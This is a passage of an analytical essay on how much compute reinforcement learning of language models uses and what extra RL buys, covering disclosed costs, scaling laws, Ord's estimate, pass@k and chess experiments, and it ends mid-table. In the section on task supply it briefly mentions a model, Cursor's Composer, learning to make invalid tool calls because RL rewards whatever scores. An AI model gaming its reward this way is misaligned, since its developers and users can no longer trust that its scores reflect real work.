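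In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi reports spending $2.6 million on RL for the Pro model, which has 42 billion active parameters, and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash model, which has 15 billion. Each training step uses 1,568 problems with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 rollouts. The average rollout is between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens long because the tasks involve long sessions with software tools. One step therefore covers 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. The RL updates for the larger Olmo 3 model processed a total of 18.7 billion tokens, equivalent to five to seven such steps.

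For the Pro model, generating the rollouts accounted for 43.8 percent of the cost, the updates for 43.5 percent and grading for 12.7 percent. Generation needs about a third as many operations as the update, so the nearly equal costs suggest that Xiaomi's chips were about a third as efficient at generation as at training. That is close to the 30 percent that Pope guessed in his lecture, and far better than the ratio in *RollPacker*. One reason is that Xiaomi doesn't wait for the slowest rollouts, but interrupts them once it has enough for an update and resumes them afterwards.

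Comparing the cost of RL with that of pretraining requires an estimate of the latter. Xiaomi pretrained the Pro model on 30 trillion tokens, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would have cost about $12 million at the price per operation that Epoch AI's figures for V3 imply, and RL would have cost 21 percent as much. At the cheaper rate that Heim and Koessler estimated ($7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP), pretraining would have cost $5.3 million, and RL 49 percent as much. The same method gives 13 to 30 percent for the Flash model, which Xiaomi pretrained on 48 trillion tokens.

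Measured in FLOP, the Pro model's share is lower, perhaps 12 to 28 percent, because generation accounts for much more of the cost than of the arithmetic. None of these figures include Xiaomi's mid-training, which prepared both models for RL partly by training them on records of agents at work.

### What the largest developers leave out

In 2025, Epoch AI described public information on RL compute as sparse and named DeepSeek as the main exception among frontier developers. Anthropic has since filed an IPO prospectus with far more financial detail than before. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free users accounted for at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training,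 research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs its chips as a single shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. The filing also doesn't divide training into pretraining and RL.

The total still gives a rough upper limit on what Anthropic spent on final RL runs. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs take 10 to 23 percent of research and development compute at three major companies. If that range applies to Anthropic, its final pretraining and RL runs cost a total of $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion in those six months. RL runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which Amodei had predicted, would fit within that limit, but this isn't evidence that Anthropic carried them out.

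The clearest change at OpenAI is in pretraining compute. Transformer reports, citing Epoch AI, that OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. RL's share of total compute can therefore rise even if RL compute doesn't. Transformer also says the cost of effective post-training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining, but it gives no figures for either.

Scale AI supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, so its work gives an indirect view of how they train models. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI's Chetan Rane said that RL accounted for more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This shows rising demand for environments, but it doesn't measure RL's share of compute, because a developer can run one environment a few times or many thousands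 of times. The rest of Scale AI's work is also probably fine-tuning data, not pretraining data, because pretraining mostly uses text that already exists.

### The figures side by side

The table gives RL as a share of pretraining, except where it states otherwise.

| Model | Date | RL compute or share | Unit | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 2025 | 0.3% of all training (whole of post-training) | FLOP | Estimated in *mSFT* |
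| DeepSeek-R1, first estimate | January 2025 | 20% | FLOP | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1, later figures | January 2025 | 147,000 hours; 5.5% | GPU-hours | Hours disclosed in *DeepSeek-R1*; share inferred |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Early 2025 | 140,000 hours; under 1% | GPU-hours; FLOP | Hours disclosed by Nvidia; share estimated by Epoch AI |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10 times o1 | Not stated | OpenAI's chart, as interpreted by Epoch AI |
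| Grok 4 | July 2025 | "Pretraining scale" | Not stated | Claimed by xAI |
| Olmo 3 32B | Late 2025 | 0.5%; about 9% | FLOP; GPU-hours | Inferred from published tokens and hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Cost | Disclosed in *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | October 2026 | $0.9 million; 13–30% | Dollars | Cost disclosed in *MiMo-V2.6*; share inferred |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | $2.6 million; 21–49% | Dollars | Cost disclosed in *MiMo-V2.6*; share inferred |

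Of the nine models, only Grok 4 supports the statement that RL is approaching pretraining scale, and that entry is a claim without a number. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's RL compute was about half its pretraining compute if pretraining used little compute. The entry for o3 isn't evidence either way, because it is given as ten times a baseline that nobody outside OpenAI knows. The other six models used far less compute for RL than for pretraining.

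Not every developer has joined the growth. Post-training for the largest OLMo 2 model took about 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and RL for the larger Olmo 3 model, including rollout generation, took about 4.8 × 10²¹. The two figures are clearly similar in size, although they cover slightly different things.

The table probably understates reinforcement-learning compute at the frontier. Developers that publish their figures tend to have less compute, and DeepSeek thought its proprietary rivals were further ahead in post-training. Premise 1 of the haven argument therefore holds if "a large share" means at least a tenth of pretraining compute, but the evidence that reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining is weak.

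The disclosed RL costs in the table range from $0.3 million to $2.6 million, which a start-up could afford. If frontier RL uses as much compute as a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would cost a haven roughly $70 million to $160 million at the two prices used above, and more once the inefficiency of generation is included.

### Epoch AI's convergence forecast

Epoch AI published its forecast in May 2025, before Grok 4 launched and before DeepSeek released its GPU-hours. R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each used about 10²³ FLOP or more for RL, and o1 and o3 might have used more. The largest training runs had each exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP overall, so RL compute was probably no more than a thousand times smaller.

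If developers kept repeating the tenfold jump from o1 to o3 every three to five months, RL compute would close a thousandfold gap in three jumps, which would take nine to fifteen months, or until about 2026. After that, it couldn't grow faster than total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. Progress in reasoning models might then slow as well.

Epoch AI cautioned that developers might run out of suitable problems, or find that skills learned in mathematics and code didn't carry over to less clear-cut work. Experiments might also take far more compute than the final runs. It also said progress might continue after compute growth slowed, if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains.

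The error in the R1 estimate barely changes the forecast, because starting from a figure three to four times lower adds only about half an order of magnitude of growth, or two to three months.

It is also safe to say that the early pace couldn't last. Tenfold growth every four months would have multiplied RL compute by about 30,000 between the release of o3 in April 2025 and October 2026. Even if o1's RL was only as large as R1's, a run would then cost between $40 billion and $90 billion at the same two prices. Anthropic's entire compute bill for the first half of 2026 was less than a quarter of the lower figure.

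The date of convergence is harder to judge. If its claim is true, xAI had reached parity by July 2025, well ahead of the forecast. DeepSeek's RL compute grew much more slowly, roughly doubling in a period when the early pace would have increased it several hundredfold. Xiaomi was still short of parity in October 2026. However, the forecast was about the developers with the largest RL runs, and neither DeepSeek nor Xiaomi has shown that it is one of them. The evidence fits convergence at the frontier around 2026, but it also fits a frontier where RL still uses a third as much compute as pretraining.

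The predicted slowdown to about fourfold a year is even harder to test, because no leading developer in the table has a series of comparable RL figures after o3. Anthropic's spending gives a partial check. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, about five times as much. Spending isn't a direct measure of FLOP, and Anthropic's RL compute could have grown faster than the total while it was still small. But once RL makes up a large share of a budget that grows fivefold a year, it can't keep growing tenfold every few months.

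Convergence also needn't be permanent, because pretraining can pull ahead again, although Epoch AI assumed that RL would grow with the overall frontier after catching up to it. OpenAI's chart of pretraining progress shows new gains since GPT-5.3. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. An RL run of 10²⁶ FLOP would match the pretraining of the largest models of 2025 but would be only a tenth the size of such a run.

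## What additional reinforcement learning buys

A developer that imports its base model pays for RL but not for pretraining, so it cares more about what a larger RL run would add than about the ratio of RL to pretraining. On a fixed base model, scores tend to rise quickly early in a run and slowly after that. Researchers disagree about how soon the slowdown begins, and about how much of the gain comes from RL itself rather than from the longer reasoning that RL makes possible.

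### The sigmoid law

Developers have long been able to predict the result of a large pretraining run from several small ones. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to do the same for RL, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips.

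Most of the runs trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The team held back 1,000 of about 53,000 problems and, every 100 updates, had the model attempt each of them 16 times. The average pass rate followed this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and the exponent B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point. The curve is a sigmoid, or flattened S, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

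The team tested the law by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, which gave a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and then continuing the run to 100,000. The later results lay close to the predicted curve. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours remained accurate up to 45,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. When fitted to the same part of the longest run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

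The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours, when the pass rate climbs almost in a straight line. The ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way across repeat runs, so small differences between ceilings mean little. The held-out test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME also rose steadily, but the law describes scores on the held-out problems.

For the longest run, the fitted midpoint was 10,909 GPU-hours and the exponent was 1.70. The table shows the formula's values for successive doublings of compute. The last row extrapolates beyond the end of the run.

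| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the possible gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 28.0% | |
| 12,500 | 55.8% | 27.8 points |
| 25,000 | 80.4% | 24.6 points |
| 50,000 | 93.0% | 12.6 points |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 4.7 points |
| 200,000 | 99.3% | 1.6 points |

Increasing compute from 6,250 to 12,500 hours brings more than a quarter of the possible gain, while increasing it from 100,000 to 200,000 takes sixteen times as many additional hours and brings less than a fiftieth of that gain.

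The ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the training recipe, and a developer can raise it by changing any of them. In one early comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Allowing rollouts of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 61 to 64.5 percent but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300, so the longer rollouts did worse at first. Scout reached a ceiling of 71 percent and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of that model's RL compute, which suggests that the base model matters a good deal. Many other recommended adjustments changed only how fast the model approached the ceiling.

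A second group did fit a power law. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tracked the error rate, the share of test problems that the model got wrong:

log(error) = −k × log(C) + E

E is a constant for each model, and the fitted values of k are all below about 0.14. At k = 0.14, ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.14, or 0.72, so a model that failed 40 percent of the problems would fail 29 percent.

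This law has no ceiling short of a perfect score, but it does not necessarily contradict the sigmoid of Khatri and colleagues. The runs used to fit the law reached only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the RL compute in Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and a power law and a sigmoid can look much the same over a short range. The sigmoid has the better record of predicting much longer runs.

### How to spend a given number of rollouts

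Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 hours of Nvidia H200 chip time to work out how best to divide a fixed number of rollouts among problems per batch, attempts per problem and updates. Their experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Problems counted as "easy" if the model solved them in 30 to 60 percent of its attempts before training, and as "hard" if it solved them in at most one in sixteen. With few attempts per problem during training, the model improved fastest at first and then levelled off, while with more attempts it kept improving for longer. The best number of attempts per problem therefore grew with the compute budget. On the easy problems it stopped growing at 512, and 2,048 attempts did no better.

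The best number of attempts per problem stopped growing sooner on the hard problems. A very large group of attempts uses much of its compute on problems the model never solves, so the developer does better to make more frequent updates on problems the model sometimes solves. The number of problems per batch mattered less. On the easy set, changing it moved the final score by 1.9 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for changing the number of attempts.

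On easy problems, the extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable, raising the share of problems it solved in all four of its tries. On hard problems, they mainly raised pass@4, the share it solved at least once in four tries. A developer that wants a dependable product would therefore divide the same budget differently from one that wants an occasional success at something very difficult.

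In theory, a developer training on a single problem should prefer more updates to more attempts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the opposite result to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. Larger groups of attempts spread the improvement more evenly across problems. Similarly, training only on very hard problems made the model forget how to solve easier ones. Replacing half of the hard problems with easy ones largely prevented this, but made the model slightly worse at the hard ones.

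A developer therefore gains more from a tenfold larger budget by redesigning the run than by continuing the old one for ten times as long.

### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

In an October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued that RL is a very inefficient way to turn compute into capability. A fuller version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, followed in November. Ord had no access to the companies' data and used charts OpenAI had shown at its launches.

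The launch of o1 included two charts of accuracy on AIME, one plotted against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both use a logarithmic compute axis that covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rises from roughly 20 to 80 percent with more inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with more RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many factors of ten. An improvement that takes 100 times as much inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

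The 10,000-fold figure is a round number. A rise of 33 points over a 100-fold increase in compute is 16.5 points per factor of ten, and at that rate a 60-point rise takes roughly 4,000 times as much compute. The chart from the o3 launch, which covers the training of both o1 and o3, shows a rise from about 26 to 88 percent over four factors of ten. At that rate, 60 points take roughly 7,000 times as much. The argument works about as well with either figure.

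The slope for RL is half the slope for inference, so ten times as much RL helps about as much as three times as much inference. Ord checked this ratio on another chart, where o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. The ratio also fits a comparison of o3 with GPT-5, but only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

Ord argues that scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because RL started with so little compute. If RL grows from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 10 percent, total training compute rises by less than a tenth. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. In October Ord expected one more tenfold increase that would add little to total compute, and in November he allowed for one or two.

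He also estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4. This estimate is much less reliable because it multiplies the exchange rate for RL by an older one between inference and pretraining, and part of the evidence for the older rate comes from programs that play board games.

Unlike a developer that pretrains its own model, an importer has no pretraining bill, so even the first tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies its training bill by nearly ten. For a run like the one behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro, that means spending $26 million instead of $2.6 million, which is still small next to the cost of a frontier pretraining run.

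### Objections and later evidence

Ord's slopes come from one company, OpenAI, and its results on one mathematics test. Controlled experiments have found a much steeper relationship between compute and gains. On the fitted curve for the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, going from 20 to 80 percent of the possible gain takes only about five times as much compute. After that the curve flattens, and no amount of further training adds much. Both results could be right if OpenAI kept changing its tasks and methods as it scaled up, so that its long, gentle line joins several steep curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. OpenAI has published too little to confirm this. But if it is right, the 10,000-fold figure describes how one developer progressed in 2024 and 2025, and better tasks or algorithms could change it.

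The comparison also treats RL and inference as alternatives, but models get much of the benefit of long reasoning only because RL taught them to use it. Ord makes this point himself, comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model he believes it came from. At equal length the newer model was only slightly better, but it could make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long, which accounted for most of its gain. He concludes that customers pay for that improvement every time they use the model. One can equally conclude that a small amount of RL gave them an expensive but valuable option.

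The exchange rate between training and inference may also not hold when spending is high. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sees some reason to think that new models improve most on earlier ones at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. If so, tripling the older model's inference would not make up for the newer model's extra training.

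Rising inference bills are also weaker evidence than they seem. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for them. Models now take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and they may use more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second makes AI progressively less economical. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to the person's stays the same.

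Some of a developer's inference spending can also contribute to training, as when DeepSeek used its specialist models to generate fine-tuning data for V3.2.

Models have kept improving since Ord wrote, but OpenAI's chart shows pretraining improving again over the same period. Outsiders can't separate the gains from RL and pretraining, so the progress doesn't show that he was wrong about RL. His claim that RL gains need ever larger multiples of compute fits both OpenAI's charts and the experiments, though the specific exchange rate between compute and gains is much less certain.

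### Reasoning for longer than in training

Ord's comparison assumes that a model can benefit from more inference. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, points out that this may depend on how long the model reasoned during RL. If no training rollout exceeded 100,000 tokens, one model might stop improving beyond that length, while another might keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

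He defines the training limit, N, as the amount of compute per task such that 99 percent of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than N. This keeps a single outlier task from raising the limit. He describes extrapolation by its ceiling, the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, and its slope, which compares progress beyond N with the earlier trend. For example, if a model scores 60 percent at N and the trend points to 80 percent at ten times N, an actual score of 70 percent gives a slope of 0.5.

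Tillman believes that the earliest reasoning models, such as o1 and R1, hardly improved beyond their training limits. He thinks developers began to overcome this only in the year before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects extrapolation to work best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. He acknowledges that outsiders can barely observe this, because they don't know how much compute developers used per task in training.

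Without extrapolation, a developer that wants its model to reason for ten times as long has to train on rollouts of about that length, so it needs more compute for RL as well as for inference. If the model can extrapolate from shorter rollouts, a fairly small RL run could produce a model that solves much harder problems for users who are willing to pay for long answers. That would help a haven with few chips for training. It would also mean that a safety test using modest inference compute could miss much of what the model can do.

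### One bit per attempt

RL is inefficient partly because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt took. Xiaomi's rollouts average at least 110,000 tokens. If each token of pretraining text carried even one bit, pretraining on the same number of tokens would provide more than 100,000 times as much information. Ord estimates more generally that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

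Most attempts supply less than one bit, because a result that everyone expected is uninformative. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of a pass-or-fail test carries an average of one bit of information when the model passes half the time. This falls to 0.08 bits for a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts, and to about 0.01 bits for one that it solves once in 1,000. It is just as low for problems that the model fails that rarely.

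The training method makes this worse, since the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores. With 16 attempts at a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 15 percent. With 512 attempts it is over 99 percent, but the developer must run all 512 to get a handful of successes. Cheng and colleagues found this trade-off on hard problems.

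Counting bits understates the value of RL. The bit from a rollout records whether the solution worked, while much of the information in ordinary text concerns names, phrasing and other details that have little to do with solving problems. But each bit takes more compute to obtain as tasks get longer. A coding job that takes a million tokens yields the same single bit as a puzzle that takes a thousand.

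Developers can get more training signal from each rollout by scoring intermediate steps, but they first have to build a reliable way to score them. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek uses, supplies a signal at every token but requires a stronger model to learn from.

### The supply of usable tasks

The arithmetic also limits useful training tasks to those the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. As the model improves, some of these tasks become too easy, so a longer run gradually uses up its supply of useful tasks. Khatri and colleagues got a higher performance ceiling when they permanently dropped any problem that the model had learned to solve in at least 90 percent of its attempts.

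Repeating problems helps for a while. Tan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on a fixed total number of examples but drew them from smaller and smaller sets, so the models saw each problem more often. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 times the models were clearly overfitting, meaning they learned the particular problems instead of the skill. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, cutting the training set from 6,000 problems to 500 reduced the largest useful number of attempts per problem from 512 to 256.

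The hypothetical developer in the section on counting compute ran a million tasks with 64 attempts at each. It could make its run ten times larger without new tasks by making 640 attempts at each or by going through the whole set ten times. If the limits from these small experiments also applied at this scale, either change would bring the run close to the most that the tasks could support. Another tenfold increase would probably need millions of new tasks.

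A computer also has to be able to score and restart a new task cheaply, because the model will attempt it dozens or hundreds of times. Mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests meet this condition, but week-long laboratory experiments and business decisions whose results appear a year later don't. A language model can judge tasks that have no exact check, which widens the range considerably. But judges make mistakes, and RL reinforces whatever earns the reward, as Cursor found when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls.

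### What a tenfold larger run would add

The gain from more reinforcement learning depends mainly on how much the developer has already done. On the curve for the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, increasing training from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours takes the model from 46 to 98 percent of its possible gain. Because the ceiling on the pass rate is 64.5 percent, this adds at most 33 points, and less if the model started well above zero. Continuing to a million GPU-hours with the same tasks and recipe would add at most another 1.4 points.

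A developer that also improves its tasks and methods should do better than the second figure. OpenAI's charts suggest a gain of about 15 points on AIME for each tenfold increase in compute, in the middle of the score range. That rate is probably the best available guide to what a competent developer could expect on this type of test, but it is of little use near the top of the scale, where a model has few points left to gain.

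The gains would be largest in mathematics and programming. Programming may keep improving with extra compute for longer, because when Khatri and colleagues trained a model on both at once, the fitted exponent was 1.09 for code and 2.05 for mathematics. If those fits hold up to 10,000 GPU-hours, a model at that point would still have 12 percent of its possible gain left in code and 7 percent in mathematics. Parts of cybersecurity should also benefit, since a program can often confirm that an attack worked.

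A developer should expect much smaller gains in fields it doesn't train on directly. Tan and colleagues trained models with RL on mathematics alone. The models improved on mathematics tests they hadn't trained for, from school arithmetic to AIME, but they gained only slightly on programming and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. A haven that used ten times as much RL compute on mathematics and code would therefore come closer to parity in those fields, but not necessarily overall.

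The estimate is weakest for agents that work for hours with software tools. Khatri and colleagues left such tasks to future work, and the other scaling experiments used short problems with a single answer. But Xiaomi now trains its models on such tasks, with rollouts several times longer than any in those experiments.

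## How far the base model limits the result

A developer that imports its base model can decide how much RL to run, but it has to start from what another developer's pretraining produced. How much that matters depends on what RL does to a model. RL may mostly make the model produce more often the good solutions it already writes occasionally, in which case a weak base would set a limit that more RL couldn't raise. But if RL creates abilities that the base model lacked, an importer with enough chips and tasks could make up for a weak base.

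### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers try to tell selection from creation by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has ten problems and a base model solves each 5 percent of the time. After RL, the model solves six of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other four.

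| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

RL has made this model about eleven times as accurate, yet the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts. If RL had created new abilities, the trained model would solve some problems that the base model never solves, and it would keep that advantage however many attempts both models were given.

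In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported a crossover of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Shen and colleagues' summary, base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning patterns the base model already favours.

When k is large, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 63 percent chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. A base model's rare successes on such a test don't all reflect sound reasoning, and some of its apparent lead at large k may come from guessing.

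In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, however, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that RL combined skills from pretraining into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that their models improved abruptly on some problems after a long stretch without progress, while on others RL failed altogether.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a solution usually has several steps. If a problem has three steps and a base model gets each one right 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem once in 8,000 attempts on average, and its pass@16 is 0.2 percent. If RL raises each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem 73 percent of the time. RL has only selected among steps the base model could already produce, but the result would look like a new ability to anyone testing only complete solutions.

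The effect is stronger for agents that work through long tasks. An agent with a 90 percent chance of getting each step right completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 37 percent of the time. Whether the base model could "already" do such a task matters little in practice, since nobody would run it tens of thousands of times.

Some users do make many attempts, though. Someone looking for a software vulnerability may need only one success in a thousand attempts, so the relevant measure for them is pass@k at large k. By that measure, a good base model with little RL could be nearly as useful as a heavily trained one.

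### Chess models from 5 million to 1 billion parameters

The dispute is hard to settle with language models. Their pretraining data is too large and mixed for anyone to tell what a base model has already seen, and a test that scores only final answers shows little about the steps that led to them. Shen and colleagues used chess because a program can check every move and the researchers control all the data.

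They pretrained models of ten sizes on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens of human games. For the RL experiments, they used four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) at various stages of pretraining. Each model got the same fine-tuning and then between 1,000 and 5,000 RL updates. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining and RL on puzzles none of the models had seen.

Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly constant number of points to pass@1. This log-linear law is a straight-line approximation to the steep middle part of the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted. The new element is that both the level and the slope of the line depend on the base model:

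R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1 after RL with compute C. L is the base model's log-perplexity on human games it hadn't seen, N is its number of parameters, and T is the number of tokens in its pretraining. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. f gives pass@1 at C_ref, and g gives the points gained for each tenfold increase in C.

Better base models led to better results at every level of RL compute. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after RL was 0.93 in magnitude after little RL (10¹⁶ FLOP) and 0.99 after a lot (10²⁰ FLOP). So RL didn't even out the differences between the base models, and scores followed pretraining loss more closely after a long RL run than before any RL. If the same holds for language models, an importer choosing between bases would learn more from their log-perplexity than from how well lightly fine-tuned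 versions perform.

Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL. The slope had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, and model size mattered about half as much. Part of this may come from where each model was on its sigmoid curve, which is flat near the bottom, so a weak model facing hard puzzles would improve slowly for a while whatever its long-run prospects. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models had the lower slopes because they were already close to a perfect score.

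The straight line has no ceiling, so it can't show whether a weak base model would eventually catch up. Only the 20-million-parameter runs had enough data to fit the full sigmoid, and in those runs the estimated ceiling also varied with pretraining loss.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

The same experiments show that the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL depends on its size. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share that gave the best pass@1 rose from 5 percent at small budgets to 32 percent at large ones. When the budget was small, more pretraining was more useful because RL on a poorly trained base achieved little. As the budget grew, the model learned less from extra pretraining games, and RL became the better use of compute.

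Part of that rise comes from keeping the model small. A 20-million-parameter network can learn only a limited amount from more games, so RL's share was bound to grow. Shen and colleagues also used their fitted law to predict the best combination when the model can grow with the budget. The predicted RL share rose more gradually, from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter one. The predicted best amount of pretraining data stayed close to the Chinchilla rule.

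An importer can't make this choice freely. If its base model has had too little pretraining for the planned RL budget, the importer has to either accept a worse result per dollar or do some continued pretraining itself, as Cursor did.

The answer is different for pass@16. RL raised pass@16 sharply at first for the smallest model, but for the larger models the score stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised it more than RL did. This is a milder version of the pattern Yue and colleagues reported.

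### What RL changed, move by move

To find out why, the team used 128 samples of each model's written-out search to estimate the probability it gave to every legal move in a position. If RL only sharpened the fine-tuned model, it would raise all the probabilities to the same power, shifting probability from unlikely moves to likely ones. This fitted the results only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied widely between positions.

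On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the top three. But it also reinforced wrong moves that the fine-tuned model had favoured, more often as the puzzles got harder. The gains and losses partly offset each other in pass@16.

Shen and colleagues call the promotion of unlikely moves "tail discovery" and treat it as evidence against pure sharpening. It is weaker evidence for creation, because a probability just under 5 percent isn't zero. A model that plays a move 5 percent of the time will more likely than not play it at least once in 16 attempts. The experiment does show that RL can greatly raise the probability of a rare correct move without doing the same for more popular wrong moves, which uniform sharpening couldn't do.

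RL also led the models to consider more and better alternatives at each point in their search, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. Training may well improve how models choose between short plans sooner than it teaches them to make longer ones, which would matter for an importer hoping to turn a modest base model into a long-running agent.

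### The mathematics test and the limits of chess

The team repeated part of the study with a language model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, 70 percent of them from a mathematical collection, and saved 14 versions at different points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each version on worked solutions and trained it with RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems.

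Again, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute grew roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. But the test used only one model size, so it doesn't show how size affects the result in language. The paper also reports only pass@1, so it doesn't help settle whether RL selects abilities the base model already has or creates new ones.

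Larger models with better bases will probably also do better after RL, since this pattern appeared in two very different settings. The numbers are less likely to carry over, because the chess models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world. Each puzzle also has one designated solution, so the reward is exact. No model exceeds 1 billion parameters, which is less than a fortieth of the active parameters in MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

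Chess models also improve much faster with extra data than language models do. In Shen and colleagues' scaling formula, doubling the data cuts the error due to limited data by about 38 percent. The exponent Hoffmann and colleagues found for language implies a cut of only about 18 percent. The best split between pretraining and RL depends on that rate, so the 32 percent for a tiny chess model can't be assumed to hold for a frontier developer's model.

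The team trained all the chess models on the same collection of games and measured their loss on similar games. An importer would choose among base models from different companies, trained on different data, so a small difference in loss between two of them may be a poor guide to which one will respond better to RL.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

Until November 2026, outsiders had almost no comparable measurements of the base models behind commercial products. OpenAI published Pachocki's perplexity chart, which begins with GPT-3.5, on 22 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He proposed perplexity partly as a basis for common limits on development, but the numbers are also relevant to how much of recent progress came from better base models.

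If log-perplexity uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, a score of L means that the model assigns the correct next token a probability of e^−L on average (geometric mean).

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
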